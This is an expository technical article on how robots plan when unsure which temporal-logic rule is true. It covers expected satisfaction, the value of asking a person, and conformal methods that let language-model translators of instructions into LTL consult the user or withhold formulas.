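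The experiments used five objects and two tasks. Twenty-one participants taught the first task, in which the robot had to place every object, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. Only 20 of the 120 possible orders are correct, so a robot that chose an order at random would fail five times in six. In the second task, with six participants, the robot had to place the dinner plate and then the bowl. The fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

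The robot maximized expected satisfaction and made no mistakes in any test run. The true formula was the most likely one for 14 of the 21 participants in the first task and for two of the six in the second. In six of the remaining 11 cases, the most likely formula differed from the true one by a single condition, and in the other five it differed by more. The robot therefore set the table correctly even when a planner that used only the most likely formula would have used a wrong rule.

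However, such a planner might still have succeeded. A wrong formula with one needless condition still leads to a correctly set table, and Shah and colleagues did not test an agent that plans with only the most likely formula. The study shows that expected satisfaction worked with beliefs learned from real teachers, but not that it worked better than another criterion.

None of the 81 test runs failed, but a true failure rate of up to about 4% per run would still be plausible if the runs were independent. The evidence is weaker because runs taught by the same person share a belief. A perfect record for 27 teachers is compatible with failures for up to about one teacher in ten. The tests also could not detect needless rules, because a robot that always put the fork down first would have passed every one.

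### Confident but wrong beliefs

In a simulation from the same paper, the robot's belief was often wrong. Each task had up to five targets and five threats, and its true formula was drawn at random. The robot started with two correct demonstrations, then received one to six more examples, either as further demonstrations or as verdicts on its own runs. Shah and colleagues simulated 200 tasks for each number of added examples and measured how spread out the final belief was and how closely its formulas resembled the true one.

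Demonstrations alone made the robot about as confident as well-chosen runs did, but less accurate, so its confidence would not have revealed the lower accuracy. Repetition can cause this because the likelihood function doubles the odds of a stricter formula with each demonstration that fits it. If a teacher happens to work in the same order eight times, the odds of an unnecessary ordering rule rise by a factor of 256, which would take the robot from even odds to 99.6% confidence in that rule.

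More demonstrations may not help if they are all alike. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah (2021) reports that in simulation, a robot that chose its own test runs identified the true formula with near certainty after eight executions, while one that learned only from demonstrations had trouble matching this with as many as 50. Human teachers did better with demonstrations than simulated teachers did, which suggests that people vary their examples or choose them with the learner in mind. Shah also treats the teacher's selectiveness as a separate factor, and found that a robot could make up for an unselective teacher if it could decide whether a demonstration or a verdict would help more.

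These studies measure how similar two formulas are by dividing the number of conditions they share by the number that appear in either. This measure does not separate harmless errors from harmful ones. The true dinner-table formula has ten conditions when written as eight placements and two ordering rules. A formula that lacks one of them scores 9/10, and a formula that adds one needless condition scores 10/11. The scores are almost equal, but the first formula can lead the robot to break the rule in half of its runs, while the second never does.

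A confident belief also removes most of the difference between the criteria that use probabilities. If a teacher in the delivery example always took the detour because it was quieter, eight demonstrations could raise the odds of φ2, the corridor ban, against φ1 from 1:1 to 256:1. With only those two candidates, an agent that follows the most likely formula and one that maximizes expected satisfaction would both choose the detour. If there is no ban, they deliver 80 of every 100 parcels instead of 95. If the belief instead confidently omitted a real ban, both agents would take the corridor on every run.

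## Asking or abstaining instead of acting

The criteria described so far all assume that the robot learns nothing during a run about which formula is true. Shah and colleagues give the planner a fixed belief in the PUnS paper, and the robot in their later training study updates its belief only between runs. This is reasonable for a robot that works alone, but in a busy building, somebody may object when the robot heads for the corridor, or answer its questions.

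### The true formula as a hidden state

If people can react, a planner can treat the true formula as a fixed, hidden part of the state. The problem is then a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent keeps a belief about the hidden part and updates it after each observation. Here the observations are people's reactions, and Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of each candidate formula after each reaction.

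Suppose the delivery robot holds belief A and drives to where the corridor and the detour split. It pauses there next to a guard, who always objects if the corridor is off limits.

- With probability 0.3, the guard objects. The robot now knows that φ2 is the true formula and takes the detour, which succeeds with probability 0.8.
- With probability 0.7, the guard says nothing. The probability of φ1 rises to 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86, and the robot takes the corridor.

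If pausing carries no penalty, expected satisfaction is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.81, compared with 0.72 for taking the detour without waiting. The robot has to pause before it enters the corridor, because one step inside makes φ2 permanently false. A later objection can still teach the robot about the rule, but it can't make that run satisfy φ2.

If the guard notices only a share h of violations, silence is weaker evidence that the corridor is allowed, and following the guard's reactions yields 0.57 + 0.24h, which beats the detour only if h is above 0.625. Below that, the robot should take the detour whether or not the guard speaks.

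Sometimes the robot can wait without losing time. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the plate must come before the fork, and a 0.4 probability that the fork must come before the plate. The robot can ask which order is right and place the other six objects while it waits for the answer. But postponing a step can also leave the robot unable to satisfy a rule. The delivery robot doesn't break the check-in rule until it hands over the parcel, but if it asks about the rule only when it reaches the recipient, it may not have enough battery left to go back to the desk.

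*Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) reports that for planning problems with hidden states (POMDPs) in general, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some controller satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1. If the controller may use only finite memory, the problem is solvable but can take exponential time. A delivery is simpler because the hidden formula never changes and the run ends. If the number of steps is limited, a planner can in principle work backwards through every sequence of actions and reactions.

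*Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) studies a related problem in which the formula is known. The agent has two separate objectives, to satisfy the formula within a fixed time and to reduce its uncertainty about whether the run has reached a "secret" state. In contrast, for a robot that maximizes expected satisfaction, information about the rule is useful only if it could change what the robot does.

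### What an answer is worth

A robot that learns the true formula before it sets off can follow the best plan for that formula. The price worth paying for a perfect answer is therefore

Σ P(φ_i) · v_i* − max over π of E(π).

The first term is the expected satisfaction when the robot knows the formula, and the second is the highest expected satisfaction it can achieve without knowing the formula. The expected regret of plan π is the first term minus E(π), so the difference between the two terms is the smallest expected regret of any plan.

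| | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected satisfaction, formula known | 0.845 | 0.9215 |
| Best expected satisfaction without asking | 0.72 | 0.855 |
| Price of a perfect answer | 0.125 | 0.0665 |
| Price of an answer about the corridor only | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| Price of an answer about check-in only | 0.035 | 0.0105 |

The robot should ask only if the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the loss from asking. If waiting for a perfect answer drains the battery and lowers every satisfaction probability by the same percentage, asking is worthwhile as long as that reduction is below 14.8% under belief A or 7.2% under belief B.

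The robot can also ask one question at a time. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.02. Under both beliefs, the robot should first ask about the corridor. If it learns that there is no ban, the probability of φ3 under belief A rises to 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14, and a question about check-in is worth 0.05, so the robot should ask that too. Under belief B, the second question is worth only about 0.011, so the robot should set off without asking it.

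An answer can be worth more when the robot is less uncertain. Suppose only φ1 and φ2 remain, and φ2, the corridor ban, has probability x. An answer is worth 0.8x if the robot would otherwise take the corridor, and 0.15(1 − x) if it would otherwise take the detour. Its value peaks at about 0.126, when x is about 0.16. At x = 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, the value is only 0.075, because the robot would take the detour without asking, and an answer could at best let it switch to a slightly more reliable route.

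A robot can sometimes act without asking and lose no expected satisfaction. In the dinner-table experiment, the robot could satisfy all 25 formulas in the same run, so by this measure it had no reason to ask which one was true. An answer could still have given it more freedom in how it set the table, but expected satisfaction doesn't count that benefit.

Penalties for broken rules can make answers much more valuable. If a violation counts as a loss of ten deliveries, a robot with belief A that cannot ask chooses plan c, which never breaks a rule but delivers only 30 parcels in 100. With a perfect answer, it would deliver an average of 84.5 in 100, also without breaking any rule. The penalty therefore raises the value of the answer from 0.125 to 0.545 deliveries per run.

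These values assume the answer is correct. If the person is wrong about the corridor with probability e, following their answer yields 0.81 − 0.33e under belief A. The robot should ignore anyone who is wrong more than about 27% of the time.

A robot without reliable probabilities can use its largest regret to decide when to stop asking questions. Regan and Boutilier stop asking once this regret falls to an acceptable level. For example, if the designer accepts a largest regret of 0.15, the delivery robot can leave once it learns that check-in is not required, without asking about the corridor.

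A robot can also ask the teacher to judge one of its own runs, choosing the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the teacher judged only complete runs, so this method is better suited to training, where breaking a rule does no harm, than to real deliveries.

### Asking during translation

A system that translates instructions into logic can ask for help before the robot has a formula at all. *ConformalNL2LTL* builds each formula piece by piece, where a piece is an operator or a basic statement. At every step, the program asks a language model for the next piece ten times and treats the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. It keeps every piece whose share is above a threshold and proceeds as follows:

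1. If one piece remains, the program adds it to the formula.
2. If several remain, a second language model answers the same question, and the program keeps only the pieces that pass the threshold for both models.
3. If there are still several, the user chooses one.
4. If no piece remains, or the user sees that none is correct, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to decide how many options to keep. For each instruction in a calibration set, the designers find the lowest share that either model gave to a correct piece at any step, and subtract it from 1 to get a score. With 200 instructions and a target of 95% correct translations, the cut-off is the 191st smallest score. If the cut-off were 0.7, the program would keep any piece that appeared in at least three of ten answers.

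The paper proves that the final formula is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the designer accepts. The proof assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration instructions, and that users choose the correct piece whenever the program offers it.

The tests used GPT-4o with DeepSeek v3 as the second model, on instructions for delivery and transport robots. For each target, the researchers ran ten trials with 20 test instructions each:

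| Target | Correct | Formulas needing the user | Correct, no second model | Formulas needing the user, no second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 95.33% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 97% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

With only 200 test translations per target, the small differences from the targets could easily be due to chance. The second model's main benefit is that users answer far fewer questions. In a separate comparison, 87.4% of formulas were correct when the program simply used GPT-4o's most frequent answer at each step.

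The system did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When its threshold was calibrated on delivery instructions and it translated instructions about communication, conversation and exploration, only 84.5% of translations were correct, against a target of 99%. Yet the share of formulas for which it consulted the user rose only from 4% to 6%. Most errors occurred because the correct piece was missing from one or both models' sets. A robot that relied on this system would have asked too rarely on unfamiliar tasks, where it needed the most help.

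### Accepting or withholding a finished formula

The SCP-NL2TL system (Wang and colleagues, August 2026) accepts or withholds each formula after a translator has completed it. It gives each formula a suspicion score from 0 to 1, the average of two measures. For the first, a language model translates the formula back into English and another model judges how far the result departs from the original instruction. The second is the share of five repeated translations that fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas.

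The system accepts a formula if its score is at or below a threshold τ. The aim is to limit the *joint risk*,

Pr(the system accepts the formula, and the formula is wrong).

To set the threshold, the designers score n calibration instructions with known correct formulas. If N(τ) is the number of wrong formulas with scores of at most τ, they choose the largest τ for which

(N(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

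The numerator has an added 1 because the next formula may also be wrong. With 200 calibration instructions and a risk budget α of 0.1, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas.

Wang and colleagues prove that the joint risk is then at most α if the new instruction is *exchangeable* with the calibration instructions, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. If each of the 201 instructions is treated in turn as the new one, with the threshold set from the other 200, a wrong formula can be accepted only if it is among the 20 least suspicious wrong formulas of the 201. At most 20 of the 201 choices therefore lead to an accepted error, which is a rate just under 0.1. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new instructions, so the rate with a particular calibration set can exceed α.

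With a budget of 0.1, the measured results were as follows, where STL is signal temporal logic and SpaTiaL is a logic that can also describe how objects are arranged:

| Translator and instructions | Wrong without selection | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, STL, simplest | 42.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.2, STL, most complex | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2, LTL, simplest | 64.9% | 0% (withheld everything) |
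| GPT-5.2, LTL, most complex | 50.3% | 9.8% |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, SpaTiaL, simplest | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, SpaTiaL, most complex | 30.9% | 8.8% |

The system withheld every formula for the simplest LTL instructions because even the least suspicious group contained too many errors. Tied scores make this more likely, since the system has to accept or withhold all formulas with the same score together, and five repeated translations can produce only a few different scores. On STL, a system that scored formulas by repeated translation alone could not guarantee a joint risk below about 0.27, while the combined score lowered that limit to about 0.05.

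### How much a good score helps

The joint risk doesn't determine how many formulas the system accepts. Suppose a translator is wrong 20% of the time and the risk budget is 5%. A perfect score would rank every correct formula ahead of every wrong one, so the system could accept the 80% that are correct and another 5% that are wrong, for a total of 85%. If the score were unrelated to correctness, 20% of the accepted formulas would be wrong, so the system could accept only 0.05/0.2 = 25% of all formulas.

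When the error rate p is above the budget α, the system can accept at most a fraction 1 − p + α of formulas with a perfect score and α/p with an uninformative one. With a budget of 0.1 and all three difficulty levels combined, it accepted 34.7% of STL formulas, where these limits were about 63% and 21%. On SpaTiaL it accepted 88.9%, close to the upper limit of about 93%.

The error rate among accepted formulas also differs from the joint risk, and it matters more to someone watching the robot carry out a formula. In the example with a 5% budget, about 6% (5/85) of the accepted formulas are wrong with the perfect score and 20% with the uninformative one. If the STL system used its whole budget of 0.1, about 29% of the formulas it accepted would be wrong.

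Wang and colleagues add a filter that withholds instructions from translation if they are unlike those in a reference set. When they set the threshold on STL instructions of medium complexity and tested it on the most complex ones, the joint risk was 0.123 without the filter, above the budget of 0.1, and 0.076 with it. When they set the threshold on the most complex instructions and tested it on medium ones, the joint risk was 0.151 with or without the filter, because the medium instructions did not look unusual beside the complex ones.

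### Does a planner need a single formula?

Conformal prediction normally returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Wang and colleagues reject this approach for translation because, they argue, a planner executes one formula and has no use for a set. Most existing LTL planners do work this way, but the reward machines of Shah and colleagues cover a whole set of formulas, and a designer can also join the formulas with "and" into a single one for an ordinary planner.

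An example from *ConformalNL2LTL* shows how keeping a set of candidate formulas can let a robot act without asking for clarification. A user tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. On one reading, the robot may make the delivery at any time. On the other, it must reach street 4 before it starts the delivery. *ConformalNL2LTL* treats the first reading as correct, so a translator that returned only the second would have made an error. But the second formula implies the first, so a robot that follows the second satisfies both. It doesn't have to ask which one the user meant unless the stricter order makes the task harder.

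Wang and colleagues' stronger argument against planning for a set of formulas is that the number of possible formulas is effectively unlimited. Planning for a set requires a list short enough to plan over, and the compilation method also requires every formula to combine a safe part with a co-safe part. The rule "every alarm must eventually lead to a stop", G(alarm → F stop), does not have this form on infinite traces. A black-box translator also supplies no reliable probabilities, so a planner that maximized expected satisfaction would have to get them elsewhere.

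The guarantees also answer different questions:

| Method | What it guarantees | For which inputs | Cost of not acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ConformalNL2LTL* | At least 1 − α of translations are correct | New instructions like the calibration set, on average | The user's time, and a failed translation if no option is correct |
| SCP-NL2TL | At most α of all instructions lead to an accepted wrong formula | New instructions exchangeable with the calibration set, on average | A withheld task, which adds nothing to the joint risk |
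| Planning for a set, by expected satisfaction | The highest probability of satisfying the true formula | The task at hand, if the belief is right | None, because the method never abstains |

Neither translation guarantee applies to an individual instruction, so a system can meet its target overall and still misread the same ambiguous command every time. Expected satisfaction does apply to the task at hand, but its stated probability of success can be wrong if the underlying belief is wrong. Both translation papers also count any formula not equivalent to the reference as an error, even if it only adds a harmless condition.

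A conformal prediction set could replace a credible set. The bound on the probability of failure for the strict version then becomes α + (1 − q), where q is the average probability of satisfying every formula in the set. This bound doesn't require probabilities for the individual formulas, but it is useful only if the set is small and its formulas are compatible.

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on what happens to the task after a formula is withheld. Suppose a correct formula is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −L, and a withheld one is worth 0. On the combined STL instructions, where about 47% of translations were wrong, accepting everything would be worth about 0.53 − 0.47L per instruction. Accepting 34.7% and using the whole risk budget would be worth about 0.25 − 0.1L, so abstaining is better only if L is above about 0.77. If a person corrects each withheld formula, making it worth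 0.7 after subtracting 0.3 for the correction, abstaining gains another 0.653 × 0.7 ≈ 0.46 per instruction. It is then better than accepting everything even if a wrong formula does no harm beyond failing the task (L = 0).
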